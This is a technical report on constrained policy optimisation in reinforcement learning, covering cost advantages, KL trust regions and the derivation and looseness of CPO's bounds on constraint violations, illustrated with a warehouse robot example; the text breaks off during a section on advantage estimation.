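# Constrained Policy Optimisation: Cost Advantages, KL Trust Regions and Limits on Safety Violations During Training

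## Costs, constraints and trust regions

Constrained policy optimisation is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Alongside the reward, the designer defines a cost and limits how much of it the agent may incur on average. At each training update, the algorithm uses data from the agent's recent behaviour to estimate how a change in behaviour would alter the cost. It keeps the change small because the estimate becomes less accurate as the new behaviour moves away from the old. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced the algorithm that gave the family its name, usually shortened to CPO.

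In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei gave the motivating example of an industrial robot arm that could damage the factory or hurt someone while learning to assemble a new product. Such accidents do no harm in a simulator, but they matter when training happens in the real world, which Ray et al. expected for problems that are hard to simulate, such as those involving people.

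### A robot with a forbidden zone

A wheeled robot, for example, might learn to drive laps of a warehouse. It earns reward for speed and incurs a cost of 1 for each time step it spends in a forbidden zone, a strip where people walk. The zone covers the inside of one corner, so the fastest route goes through it.

At every step the robot is in some state (its position, heading and speed) and takes an action (steering and throttle). Its policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward return of a policy is the total reward it brings in on average, with later rewards counting for less:

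$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\right]$$

The return is the sum of the rewards $r_t$, each multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $t$ is the step and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number just below 1. The cost return $J_C(\pi)$ is the same sum with costs in place of rewards. With $\gamma=0.99$, a step in the zone at the start adds 1 to the cost return, and one a hundred steps later adds 0.37. A robot that never leaves the zone has a cost return of 100, and one that is in the zone on a random 5% of its steps has a cost return of 5.

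The standard model of such a problem without the cost is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions and a limit $d$ for each. A policy is feasible if $J_C(\pi)\le d$ for every cost, and the task is to find the feasible policy with the highest reward return. For the robot, let $d=5$.

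When the problem is small and the designer knows all its probabilities, linear programming solves a CMDP exactly. Achiam and colleagues pointed out that no comparable method existed for problems with many dimensions, such as controlling a walking robot with a neural network. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still covers CMDPs, cost returns and CPO in its chapter on safety.

The limit applies to the average over runs. A robot that spends 5% of steps in the zone in every run has a cost return of 5 and is feasible. So is a robot that stays out of the zone in nineteen runs out of twenty and spends the whole of the twentieth inside it, because its average is also 5.

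### Why not one fixed penalty?

An alternative is to subtract the cost from the reward with a fixed weight $\lambda$ and run ordinary reinforcement learning on the result. Ray and colleagues had two objections. First, nobody can work out the right $\lambda$ before training from a requirement such as "cost return at most 5". If the weight is too small, the robot is unsafe, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. Achiam and colleagues saw both failures on one task, with weights of 1 and 5. Second, even a weight that eventually produces a safe robot does not limit unsafe behaviour during training.

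Finding a good weight can take a lot of computation. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example from outside reinforcement learning, switching off at least half of a neural network's parameters. Finding an acceptable penalty took seven full training runs, where a constrained method needs one. They also argue that penalties weaken accountability, because lowering $\lambda$ looks like routine tuning even when it relaxes a safety requirement as much as visibly raising the limit from 5 to 8.

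In some problems no fixed weight works. Suppose that on each lap the robot either cuts through the zone, for a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, or goes round it, for a reward of 1 and no cost, and that the limit allows an average cost of one half per lap. The best feasible policy cuts through on half the laps. Under a fixed penalty, cutting through is worth $2-\lambda$ and going round is worth 1, so the robot should always cut through if $\lambda$ is below 1 and never if it is above 1. At exactly 1, every mixture of the two is worth the same, including mixtures that break the limit. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) generalises the argument: a problem with a single reward always has a best policy that does not randomise, but some CMDPs can only be solved by a policy that does. *ReLOAD* (2023) calls the belief that a fixed weight is always enough "the scalarization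 fallacy", and notes an exception for limits so extreme that one of the quantities dominates.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in a natural task, where an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions. They also found that Lagrangian methods, which adjust $\lambda$ during training, need not settle on an optimal policy, although an agent that keeps adjusting $\lambda$ while it acts does meet its requirements in the long run.

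Ramirez and colleagues argue against penalties only for non-negotiable requirements, and accept penalties for soft preferences. A more basic worry is that someone still has to write the cost function. If the designer draws the forbidden zone a metre too narrow, the robot can satisfy its limit and still run into people. Ray and colleagues discuss this criticism and conjecture in response that a separate cost should carry over between tasks better than a reward does, since "do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building.

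### The cost advantage

To improve a policy, the algorithm needs to know which actions are to blame for the cost. Three quantities do this work, and each exists in a reward version and a cost version. The value $V_C(s)$ is the discounted cost to expect from state $s$ onwards under the current policy. The action-value $Q_C(s,a)$ is the cost to expect if the robot takes action $a$ first and follows the current policy after that. The cost advantage is the difference:

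$$A_C(s,a)=Q_C(s,a)-V_C(s)$$

The sign is easy to get backwards. A positive reward advantage is good news, but a positive cost advantage means more cost than usual.

Suppose the robot at the corner cuts through the zone with probability 0.2 and swings wide with probability 0.8. Cutting through leads to an expected future cost of 3, and swinging wide to 1.75. The value at the corner is $0.2\times3+0.8\times1.75=2$, so the cost advantage is $+1$ for cutting through and $-0.25$ for swinging wide. The advantages always sum to zero when weighted by the current probabilities.

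If an update lowers the probability of cutting through to 0.1, the average cost advantage at the corner becomes $0.1\times1+0.9\times(-0.25)=-0.125$. The predicted change in cost return is this average multiplied by the share of discounted time the robot spends at the corner, say 4%, and by $1/(1-\gamma)=100$, which gives a fall of 0.5.

### Why large changes are risky

That prediction rests on an assumption, which an exact formula for the difference between two policies brings out:

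$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi'}(s)\,\pi'(a|s)\,A_C^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The symbol $d^{\pi'}$ is the share of discounted time that the new policy $\pi'$ spends in each state. These shares are unknown until the new policy is run, so $d^{\pi}$, the shares under the old policy, is used instead because data for it already exist. The resulting estimate is called the surrogate, and the 4% above is an example.

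The substitution does little harm when the change is small. But suppose the update raised the probability of cutting through from 0.2 to 0.9. The robot would lap faster, meet the corner more often, and leave it at speeds and angles it seldom reached under the old policy. The old data contain few steps from those states, so the surrogate gives them almost no weight, however high their costs are.

So the algorithm needs a measure of how far apart two policies are. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the action probabilities. Between cutting through with probability 0.2 and with probability 0.1, it is $\tfrac12(0.1+0.1)=0.1$. KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) averages the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities:

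$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}=0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1}+0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.9}\approx0.044$$

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It also depends on the order of the policies, and swapping them in the example gives 0.037. TRPO puts the old policy first and CPO the new one. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), which applies the TRPO bound to training with automatically checkable rewards, notes that the guarantee of improvement holds in either order. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is never more than $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. In the example, this bound is 0.15 and the true total variation is 0.1. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016), a forerunner of CPO, used the inequality to connect a limit on KL divergence with a guarantee about returns.

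### From Kakade and Langford to CPO

The idea of limiting each step goes back to *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002), which mixes the policy that looks best into the current one. If the new policy's actions have a positive average advantage over the states the current policy visits, mixing in a small enough share of the new policy is certain to raise the return, but switching to it completely can lower the return badly.

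Mixtures are awkward to use with neural networks. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extended the guarantee to any policy that assigns probabilities to actions, with a penalty that grows with the KL divergence. The theoretical penalty made the steps very small, so the practical method, TRPO, caps the KL divergence instead. It runs the current policy, estimates the advantages from the data, and looks for the policy with the highest surrogate return among those whose average KL divergence from the current one is at most $\delta$. That set of policies is the trust region, and $\delta$ is its radius. TRPO then repeats the process with new data.

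The theory called for a cap on the KL divergence at every state, but this would mean an impractical number of constraints, so Schulman and colleagues capped the average across states instead. With $\delta=0.01$, the robot can change its probability at the corner from 0.2 to 0.1, because the KL divergence there is 0.044 and the corner accounts for only 4% of visits, which makes the average less than 0.002. Changing the probability to 0.9 gives a KL divergence of 1.36 at the corner and 0.055 on average, which exceeds the limit. The same change would be allowed at a corner the robot hardly ever visited.

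CPO keeps the trust region and also requires that, for each cost, the current cost return plus the surrogate's predicted change not exceed the limit $d$. Since the surrogate can be wrong, the new policy may still exceed the limit, but Achiam and colleagues derived a bound on the excess.

### What "safe" can mean

Researchers use the word for at least three different aims, and a method can achieve one and fail at another.

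The most modest safety requirement covers only the final policy. The robot may drive through the zone for weeks during training, provided its final policy has a cost return of at most 5. As Achiam and colleagues observed, a standard Lagrangian method guarantees nothing about the policies used before that. This is enough when training takes place in a simulator.

CPO aims to produce a safe policy at every update, so that $J_C(\pi_k)\le d$ for each $k$. *Constrained Policy Optimization* claims guarantees of "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", but *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists CPO as having no safety guarantee during or after training. The word "near" probably explains much of the disagreement, because the theory allows the cost to exceed the limit and the algorithm used in practice only approximates the theoretical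 update. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring safety during training by the average cost over the whole of training, and safety after training by the cost of the final policy.

The strictest aim is to have no unsafe events at all, but a CMDP limit of 5 allows many. If the robot trains for 500 updates of 10,000 steps each and is in the zone on 5% of steps throughout, it never exceeds its limit, yet it spends 250,000 steps among the people the zone was meant to protect. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers problems in which the constraint must hold with probability 1 even during training, with applications in planetary exploration and healthcare.

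A limit on the probability of any unsafe event falls between a limit on the average and a guarantee of safety, and a cost limit can help enforce it. Wachi and colleagues show that the chance of entering the unsafe zone at least once is never more than the expected number of steps spent there. A limit of 5 expected steps therefore doesn't usefully bound that chance, but a limit of 0.05 keeps it to at most 5%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study with humanoid and aerial robots, builds this bound into the cost itself. For a run of 1,000 steps and a 5% limit on the chance of failure, each unsafe step has a cost of 0.99995, each safe step has a cost of −0.00005, and the expected total must not exceed zero. Without discounting, any policy that meets this condition avoids the unsafe zone for the whole run with probability at least 95%. Discounting introduces an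 error that shrinks as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The condition is stricter than necessary, because a robot that enters the zone in one run out of fifty and stays there for ten steps fails it, even though its chance of failure is only 2%.

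## What is proved about the cost after one update

CPO has to estimate a new policy's cost return before running it, using only data from the old policy. The theory behind the algorithm bounds how far the new policy's actual cost return can be from this estimate.

### From an exact formula to an estimate

Let $\pi$ be the old policy and $\pi'$ the new one. The exact formula for the difference in their cost returns rests on a cancellation. By definition, the cost advantage $A_C(s_t,a_t)$ is the average of $c_t+\gamma V_C(s_{t+1})-V_C(s_t)$, where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $V_C$ is the value under the old policy. Now run the new policy, multiply each of these terms by $\gamma^t$ and add them up:

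$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\left[c_t+\gamma V_C(s_{t+1})-V_C(s_t)\right]=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t c_t-V_C(s_0)$$

Every value after the first appears twice with opposite signs, so only $V_C(s_0)$ survives. Averaged over runs, the right-hand side is $J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)$, because both policies start from the same states. The left-hand side is the total discounted cost advantage that the new policy collects. Write $\bar a(s)$ for the average cost advantage in state $s$ when the new policy chooses the action. Sorting the total by state instead of by time step then gives

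$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi'}(s)\,\bar a(s)$$

Kakade and Langford gave this identity in 2002, and Schulman and colleagues prove it by the same cancellation. The identity holds exactly, no matter how different the two policies are.

With the old policy's state shares $d^{\pi}$ in place of $d^{\pi'}$, the surrogate's predicted change in cost return is

$$\widehat{\Delta}_C(\pi')=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\,\bar a(s)$$

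The actions here still come from the new policy. The algorithm can compute both policies' action probabilities, so it can use the actions in the old data instead and weight each by the ratio $\pi'(a|s)/\pi(a|s)$.

At the old policy, the surrogate and the true cost return have the same value and the same slope. A small enough step that lowers the surrogate therefore lowers the true cost return too. Schulman and colleagues point out that matching value and slope don't determine how small the step must be.

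### A two-step example

A small example shows where the error comes from. An agent stands outside a room and enters with probability $p$. Inside, with probability $q$, it takes an action that costs 1. This action comes at the second step, so its cost is discounted once. The agent then stays in a final state with no further cost. Its cost return is $J_C=\gamma pq$.

Suppose $p$ and $q$ both rise from 0.1 to 0.2. The true cost return goes from $0.01\gamma$ to $0.04\gamma$.

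The surrogate has two parts, one from outside the room and one from inside. Outside, entering leads to an expected cost of $0.1\gamma$ under the old policy, against an average of $0.01\gamma$, so the cost advantage is $+0.09\gamma$ for entering and $-0.01\gamma$ for staying out. The new policy's average cost advantage there is $0.2\times0.09\gamma-0.8\times0.01\gamma=0.01\gamma$. Inside, the cost advantages are $+0.9$ and $-0.1$, and the new policy's average is $0.1$. The old policy enters the room in one run out of ten, so the inside part adds $0.1\gamma\times0.1=0.01\gamma$. The predicted rise is $0.02\gamma$, which makes the predicted cost return $0.03\gamma$.

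The missing $0.01\gamma$ is the product of the two changes, $\gamma\,\Delta p\,\Delta q$. The new policy enters the room twice as often and is twice as dangerous once inside, but the surrogate weights the added danger by the old frequency of visits. With a limit of $0.03\gamma$, this update would exactly meet the surrogate constraint, but the new policy's cost would be a third over the limit.

Schulman and colleagues explain the error using coupling, in which both policies use the same random numbers so that they choose the same action as often as possible. In the room problem, the coupled policies differ on whether to enter in 10% of runs, and on whether to take the costly action in 10% of visits. The surrogate accounts for the first difference in a run but not for later ones. The two differences occur together in 1% of runs, which produces the missing $0.01\gamma$. Halving both 10% rates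 would cut the error to a quarter.

Substitutions other than swapping the state shares are also possible. *Revisit Policy Optimization in Matrix Form* (Luan, Chang and Precup, 2019) writes the identity with matrices and lists six ways of placing the old and new policies in it. One is the exact formula, two never change with the new policy, and one is the surrogate that TRPO and CPO use. The other two have the wrong slope even for tiny changes. In the room problem, one of these two ignores the change in $p$ and the other ignores the change in $q$, so both predict $0.02\gamma$.

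### Bounding the error

Subtracting the surrogate from the exact formula leaves

$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\left(d^{\pi'}(s)-d^{\pi}(s)\right)\bar a(s)$$

Hölder's inequality limits a sum of products like this one. In the form needed here, the sum is at most the total size of the first factors times the largest of the second:

$$|\text{error}|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\left\|d^{\pi'}-d^{\pi}\right\|_1\,\epsilon_C,\qquad \epsilon_C=\max_s\left|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\left[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\right]\right|$$

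The double bars mean the sum of absolute differences over all states. $\epsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value, in any state, of the new policy's average cost advantage. At the warehouse corner, where the robot halved its probability of cutting through the forbidden zone, the average was $-0.125$, so $\epsilon_C$ is at least 0.125 for that update. Because of the absolute value, a state where the new policy is much safer weakens the guarantee as much as one where it is much more dangerous. The average is zero when the policies are identical, so $\epsilon_C$ shrinks along with the step.

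Hölder's inequality has other forms, which measure the two factors differently. Achiam and colleagues suggest that one of them might give a more useful bound.

The next task is to limit the shift in visited states. Each state's share of discounted time has two sources, runs that start there and moves into it from other states:

$$d^{\pi}=(1-\gamma)\mu+\gamma P_{\pi}d^{\pi}$$

Here $\mu$ holds the starting probabilities and $P_\pi$ the probabilities of moving between states under $\pi$. Writing the same equation for $\pi'$ and subtracting gives

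$$d^{\pi'}-d^{\pi}=\gamma P_{\pi'}\left(d^{\pi'}-d^{\pi}\right)+\gamma\left(P_{\pi'}-P_{\pi}\right)d^{\pi}$$

The first term on the right is the existing difference carried forward by one step. Moving probability between states cannot increase its total size. The second term is the fresh difference that the new action choices create, and its size is at most $2\gamma$ times the average total variation between the two policies. If $D$ is the size of the whole shift, then $D\le\gamma D+2\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}[D_{TV}(s)]$, and therefore

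$$\left\|d^{\pi'}-d^{\pi}\right\|_1\le\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\left[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\right]$$

This lemma first appeared in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, with a proof that uses matrix inverses. It improves on earlier bounds by using, on the right-hand side, the average divergence over states the old policy visits, which can be estimated from that policy's data. Earlier bounds used the largest divergence at any state, which cannot be measured when most states are unknown. Peter Chen independently derived an equivalent bound at about the same time, and Achiam and colleagues thank him in their paper.

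What remains is to go from total variation to the KL divergence that the trust region limits. Pinsker's inequality does this at each state, and since the average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average (Jensen's inequality), the average total variation is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. Putting everything together,

$$\left|J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)-\widehat{\Delta}_C(\pi')\right|\le\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

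The room problem shows how much each inequality gives away. With $\gamma=0.99$, and with the update's actual average KL divergence (0.0005) in place of $\delta$, the figures are:

| Stage of the proof | Bound on the error |
|---|---|
| Actual error | 0.0099 |
| After Hölder's inequality | 0.0198 |
| After the lemma on visited states | 2.18 |
| After Pinsker's and Jensen's inequalities | 30.9 |

The cost return in this problem can never exceed 0.99, so the finished bound is useless here. Much of the looseness comes from the lemma, which allows a shift in visited states to persist for about 100 steps at this discount factor, whereas in the room problem the shift lasts for one step. Jensen's inequality also loosens the bound a lot. The agent spends nearly all its discounted time in the final state, where the two policies agree, and the square root of an average gives a loose bound when the policies'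 differences are spread so unevenly across states.

Achiam and colleagues call their bounds tight, meaning that both sides are zero when the new policy equals the old one. Their theorem is more general than the version above because it allows any function of the state in place of $V_C$. If that function is the new policy's value function, the error term vanishes and the bound becomes an equality. But to use this equality, an algorithm would have to evaluate every candidate policy, which the surrogate is designed to avoid.

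### Two guarantees

Consider first a version of TRPO that ignores reward and only minimises cost. It picks the policy in the trust region with the lowest surrogate cost. The old policy is itself in the trust region and has a predicted change of zero, so the chosen policy's predicted change is zero or less. Adding the worst possible error gives

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

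Achiam and colleagues state this result for reward, as a limit on how much a trust region update can lower the return. Treating cost as negative reward gives the form above. So even an update made only to reduce cost, such as CPO's recovery step, may increase it.

The main guarantee follows almost as quickly. CPO only accepts a new policy if $J_C(\pi_k)+\widehat{\Delta}_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d$, where $d$ without a superscript is the cost limit. Since the true cost return differs from this prediction by no more than the error bound,

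$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With several costs, each has its own limit and its own $\epsilon_C$.

The proof assumes exact values for all the averages the algorithm uses, including $J_C(\pi_k)$, the advantages and the KL divergence. In practice, the algorithm estimates them from a batch of runs. If the estimate of $J_C(\pi_k)$ is too low, the true cost can exceed the limit by that much more. In an experiment with a simulated humanoid, Achiam and colleagues used batches of 50,000 steps and runs of up to 1,000 steps, which gives 50 runs per update if all are full length. If the discounted cost varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5, the average of 50 runs would typically be off by about 0.7.

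In theory, errors in the advantages do limited harm. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* gives a version of the bound for estimated advantages. If no estimate is wrong by more than $c$, the additional error in the cost return is at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,c/(1-\gamma)$. The denominator has only one factor of $1-\gamma$ because an error in an advantage changes the estimated effect of an action but not which states the agent visits. This version does not cover the noise from a finite batch. Schulman and colleagues leave errors in the advantages out of their theory for simplicity.

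The proof also assumes that the algorithm solves the constrained problem exactly, but for a neural network it solves a simplified version and then checks the result with a line search.

Finally, the guarantee applies only if the update problem has a solution. It has one whenever the current policy meets the limit, because keeping that policy unchanged satisfies every condition. But the guarantee allows the next policy to exceed the limit, and there may then be no policy in the trust region with a predicted cost below $d$. Starting from a policy that meets the limit therefore ensures a solution for the first update, but not necessarily for later ones.

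Achiam and colleagues wrote down an update without this weakness. It adds the error bound to the predicted cost before comparing the total with the limit, and subtracts a similar term from the predicted reward. In its exact form, this update never breaks the limit and never lowers the reward return. They gave it up because its steps would be too small.

*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* makes the penalty computable in advance by replacing the reward version of $\epsilon_C$ with $A_{\max}$, the largest advantage of any action in any state. At a state where the total variation is $D_{TV}$, the new policy's average advantage is at most $2A_{\max}D_{TV}$, while the penalty is $2A_{\max}D_{TV}\times\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the penalty is at least 99 times the gain. Whenever $\gamma$ is above one half, the penalty exceeds any possible gain, so the best update under this rule is to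 leave the policy unchanged. The guarantee that returns never fall then holds trivially. The paper mentions a smaller, heuristic penalty as an alternative, but using it gives up the guarantee.

### The bound at CPO's own settings

For all their experiments, Achiam and colleagues used $\gamma=0.995$ and $\delta=0.01$. The excess that the theorem allows is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times0.995}{0.005^2}\,\epsilon_C\approx5{,}629\,\epsilon_C$$

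If each step costs 0 or 1, the cost return can never exceed $1/(1-\gamma)=200$. The theorem therefore limits the cost return only if $\epsilon_C$ is below about 0.035. In every state, including those the agent has never seen, the new policy's choice of action would have to change the expected future cost by less than 1/28 of the cost of one unsafe step. In the warehouse corner, a fairly modest change gave $\epsilon_C = 0.125$, for which the allowed excess is 704.

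The cost limits in the experiments were between 0.1 and 10. In the task with the 0.1 limit, a simulated point-like robot gathers apples and avoids bombs. The map has eight bombs, each with a cost of 1, so the worst possible cost return is below 8.

One could try to guarantee that the cost stays within the limit by setting the target below the limit by the allowed excess. For a limit of 5, this requires $\epsilon_C$ below 0.0009, since otherwise the target is negative.

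Shrinking the trust region is no more practical. When $\epsilon_C=1$, $\delta$ would have to be about $3\times10^{-10}$ to bring the excess down to 1, which is about 30 million times smaller than the value used. If the warehouse robot changed its behaviour by the same amount in every state, it could then lower the probability of cutting through only from 0.2 to about 0.19999 in one update. Getting to 0.1 would take more than ten thousand updates, each with a new batch of data. This calculation overstates how small $\delta$ must be, because $\epsilon_C$ would fall below 1 for such tiny steps, but the value of $\epsilon_C$ is not available to the algorithm in advance.

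The bound is large mainly because it divides by $(1-\gamma)^2$, which multiplies it by 40,000. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ is reasonable, since returns are also on that scale. The other comes from the lemma on visited states and makes the bound grow faster than the largest possible return as $\gamma$ approaches 1. *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (2021) describes the bounds for TRPO and CPO as degenerate in this limit and calls their use questionable when $\gamma$ is close to 1. It derives a bound that changes continuously with $\gamma$ and approaches a bound for long-run average reward instead of growing without limit.

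*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025), which proposes a different kind of safe learning algorithm, states that trust region methods such as CPO offer no formal guarantee that an update is safe, even late in training, and that the accuracy of the bound depends heavily on the size of the trust region. Taken literally, the first claim seems too strong for the idealised update, because there is a correct proof that its cost can exceed the limit only by a bounded amount. The claim is about right as a description of what the proof guarantees at $\delta=0.01$. If CPO keeps costs near the limit in practice, the more likely reason is that the surrogate has the correct slope and the algorithm measures the cost again before every update.

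### Rarely visited states

The bound is loose, but the real error can still be large. Suppose the warehouse has an annex behind a one-way gate, and a robot that slips through stays in the annex for the rest of the run. Under the old policy, the robot slips through with probability one in a million per step and, once in the annex, spends 0.1% of its steps in a forbidden zone. An update raises that probability to one in ten thousand. It also changes how the robot drives in the annex, where there are almost no data, so that it spends every step there in the forbidden zone.

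With $\gamma=0.99$, the average KL divergence of this update is 0.001, a tenth of the usual radius. The surrogate predicts a cost return of 0.011, but the true value is 0.98, about ninety times as high.

The KL divergence at the annex alone is 6.9, but the old policy spends only 0.01% of its discounted time there, so the annex adds 0.0007 to the average. An average KL limit weights each state by how often the old policy visits it, so it barely constrains the new policy in the rarest states. This is a problem for safety because a policy that has learned to avoid danger rarely visits dangerous states.

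The example also shows that the squared horizon is not just an artefact of the proof. The total variation form of the theorem allows an error of 3.9 here, about four times the actual error of 0.97. The bound can be this close when one slip affects the rest of the run.

The annex enters the theorem through $\epsilon_C$, a maximum over all states that is close to 1 for this update. The formula is correct for rare states, but CPO neither measures nor limits $\epsilon_C$, the term that accounts for them.

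The original theory of TRPO limits the KL divergence at every state. Let $\alpha$ be the largest total variation at any state, and let $A_{\max}$ now be the largest cost advantage of any single action, again ignoring its sign. The average cost advantage of the new policy in a state cannot exceed $2\alpha A_{\max}$, so $\epsilon_C$ cannot either. Putting this into the total variation form of the bound, and replacing the average total variation by $\alpha$, gives

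$$|\text{error}|\le\frac{4\gamma A_{\max}\,\alpha^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\le\frac{2\gamma A_{\max}\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The first inequality is Schulman and colleagues' theorem, stated for cost. To relate total variation to KL divergence, they used a weaker inequality than Pinsker's, so their constant is still 4 in the KL version.

This bound is linear in $\delta$, so halving the radius halves it, whereas the bound under an average limit falls by only 29% if $\epsilon_C$ stays the same. The difference arises because a limit at every state also keeps $\epsilon_C$ small. At $\gamma=0.995$ and $A_{\max}=1$, an allowed error of 1 requires a radius of about $1.3\times10^{-5}$, which is about 800 times smaller than 0.01 but 40,000 times larger than the radius required under an average limit when $\epsilon_C=1$. In the annex, a limit of 0.01 at every state would have let the share of steps in the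 forbidden zone rise from 0.1% to about 0.8%, rather than to 100%. With the same increase in slipping through, the cost return would have been 0.008.

Schulman and colleagues could run the version with a limit at every state on only one of their tasks, balancing a pole on a cart with a six-parameter policy. That version learned somewhat more slowly than the one with an average limit, and they concluded that the two have a similar effect. This is reasonable evidence about how well TRPO learns but weak evidence about safety, because they compared average reward over five runs, which a rare disaster would barely change. Substituting an average limit is still standard. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*, for example, also derives its guarantee from the maximum and then limits the average over a batch.

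*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a bound that grows more slowly with the horizon. It applies to undiscounted sequences of $T$ steps, where the counterpart of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is $T^2$. KL divergences add up along a sequence, so after $t$ steps the two policies' distributions over what has happened have a KL divergence of at most $t\delta$. Applying Pinsker's inequality to this total gives a bound on total variation that grows with $\sqrt{t}$, whereas adding up the bounds for individual steps gives one that grows with $t$. For small divergences, the resulting error bound is $\tfrac43T^{3/2}\delta$. For 1,000 steps, $T^{3/2}$ is about 32 times smaller than $T^2$. The bound still needs a limit on the divergence at every step, so it does not help with rare states when only the average divergence is limited.

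### Drift over many updates

The trust region limits the distance between one policy and the next, not the distance from the first policy. And small KL divergences add up faster than one might expect. *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (2026), which names safe reinforcement learning as an application, considers policies that draw their actions from a normal distribution, as those in CPO's experiments do. If the first step has a small divergence $\epsilon_1$ and the second $\epsilon_2$, the divergence between start and end can be as large as

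$$\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2+2\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_2}=\left(\sqrt{\epsilon_1}+\sqrt{\epsilon_2}\right)^2$$

apart from smaller terms. Two equal steps can thus produce four times the divergence of one, and $n$ equal steps can produce about $n^2$ times as much.

Suppose the robot's steering angle is normally distributed with a fixed spread. Moving the mean by $m$ standard deviations gives a KL divergence of $m^2/2$, so a radius of 0.01 allows a shift of 0.14 standard deviations per update. Ten such updates in the same direction move the mean by 1.4 standard deviations, which gives a divergence of 1 from the first policy. After 500 updates, the mean has moved by 71 standard deviations and the divergence is 2,500. If the 500 updates went in unrelated directions, which is possible when the policy controls many motors, the divergence would be about 5. Real training presumably falls between the two.

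Under CPO's main guarantee, the allowed excess over the cost limit does not accumulate across updates, as long as every update has a feasible solution. The algorithm measures the cost return afresh at each update and compares it with the same limit, so the formula for the allowed excess is the same at update 500 as at update 1. The guarantee for pure cost minimisation is weaker because it compares each policy only with the one before. The allowed increases therefore add up, and after 500 updates the proof permits a total increase equal to the sum of all 500.

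Drift also makes it less useful to test a policy before training continues. An operator might supervise the robot for a month and find its first policy safe throughout the warehouse, including the annex. After 500 updates, each within the trust region, that month of supervision is little evidence of how the robot will drive there.

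## How the update is computed in practice

CPO's update problem is too hard to solve directly for a neural network with thousands of parameters. Achiam and colleagues instead solve an approximation in which reward and cost are linear in the parameters and the trust region is an ellipsoid. They then check the resulting update on the data before adopting it.

One iteration runs as follows:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of steps and record the states, actions, rewards and costs.
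2. Estimate the reward advantage and the cost advantage of every action in the batch.
3. Compute how reward, cost and KL divergence respond to small changes in the network's parameters.
4. Solve the simplified problem for a proposed step.
5. Shorten the step until it passes checks on the batch, or keep the old policy if it never does.
6. Retrain the networks that predict future reward and cost, discard the batch and start again.

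### Estimating the advantages

The cost return is easy to estimate by averaging over the runs in the batch. Advantages are harder to estimate because a batch rarely contains the same state twice. CPO therefore trains two extra networks, called critics, to predict the values $V(s)$ and $V_C(s)$.

With a critic $\hat V_C$, a single step already gives an estimate of the cost advantage:

$$\delta_t=c_t+\gamma\hat V_C(s_{t+1})-\hat V_C(s_t)$$

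This has little noise, but it is wrong wherever the critic is wrong. The alternative is to add up the costs that actually followed, to the end of the run, and subtract $\hat V_C(s_t)$. That sum barely depends on the critic, but it includes all the luck of the remaining run. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) introduced a compromise, which adds up the one-step estimates with shrinking weights:

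$$\hat A_C(s_t,a_t)=\delta_t+\gamma\kappa\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\kappa)^2\delta_{t+2}+\cdots$$

The number $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1. (The papers call it $\lambda$, which this report uses for something else below.) At $\kappa=0$ only the one-step estimate remains, and at $\kappa=1$ the critic's later predictions cancel, leaving the observed costs.

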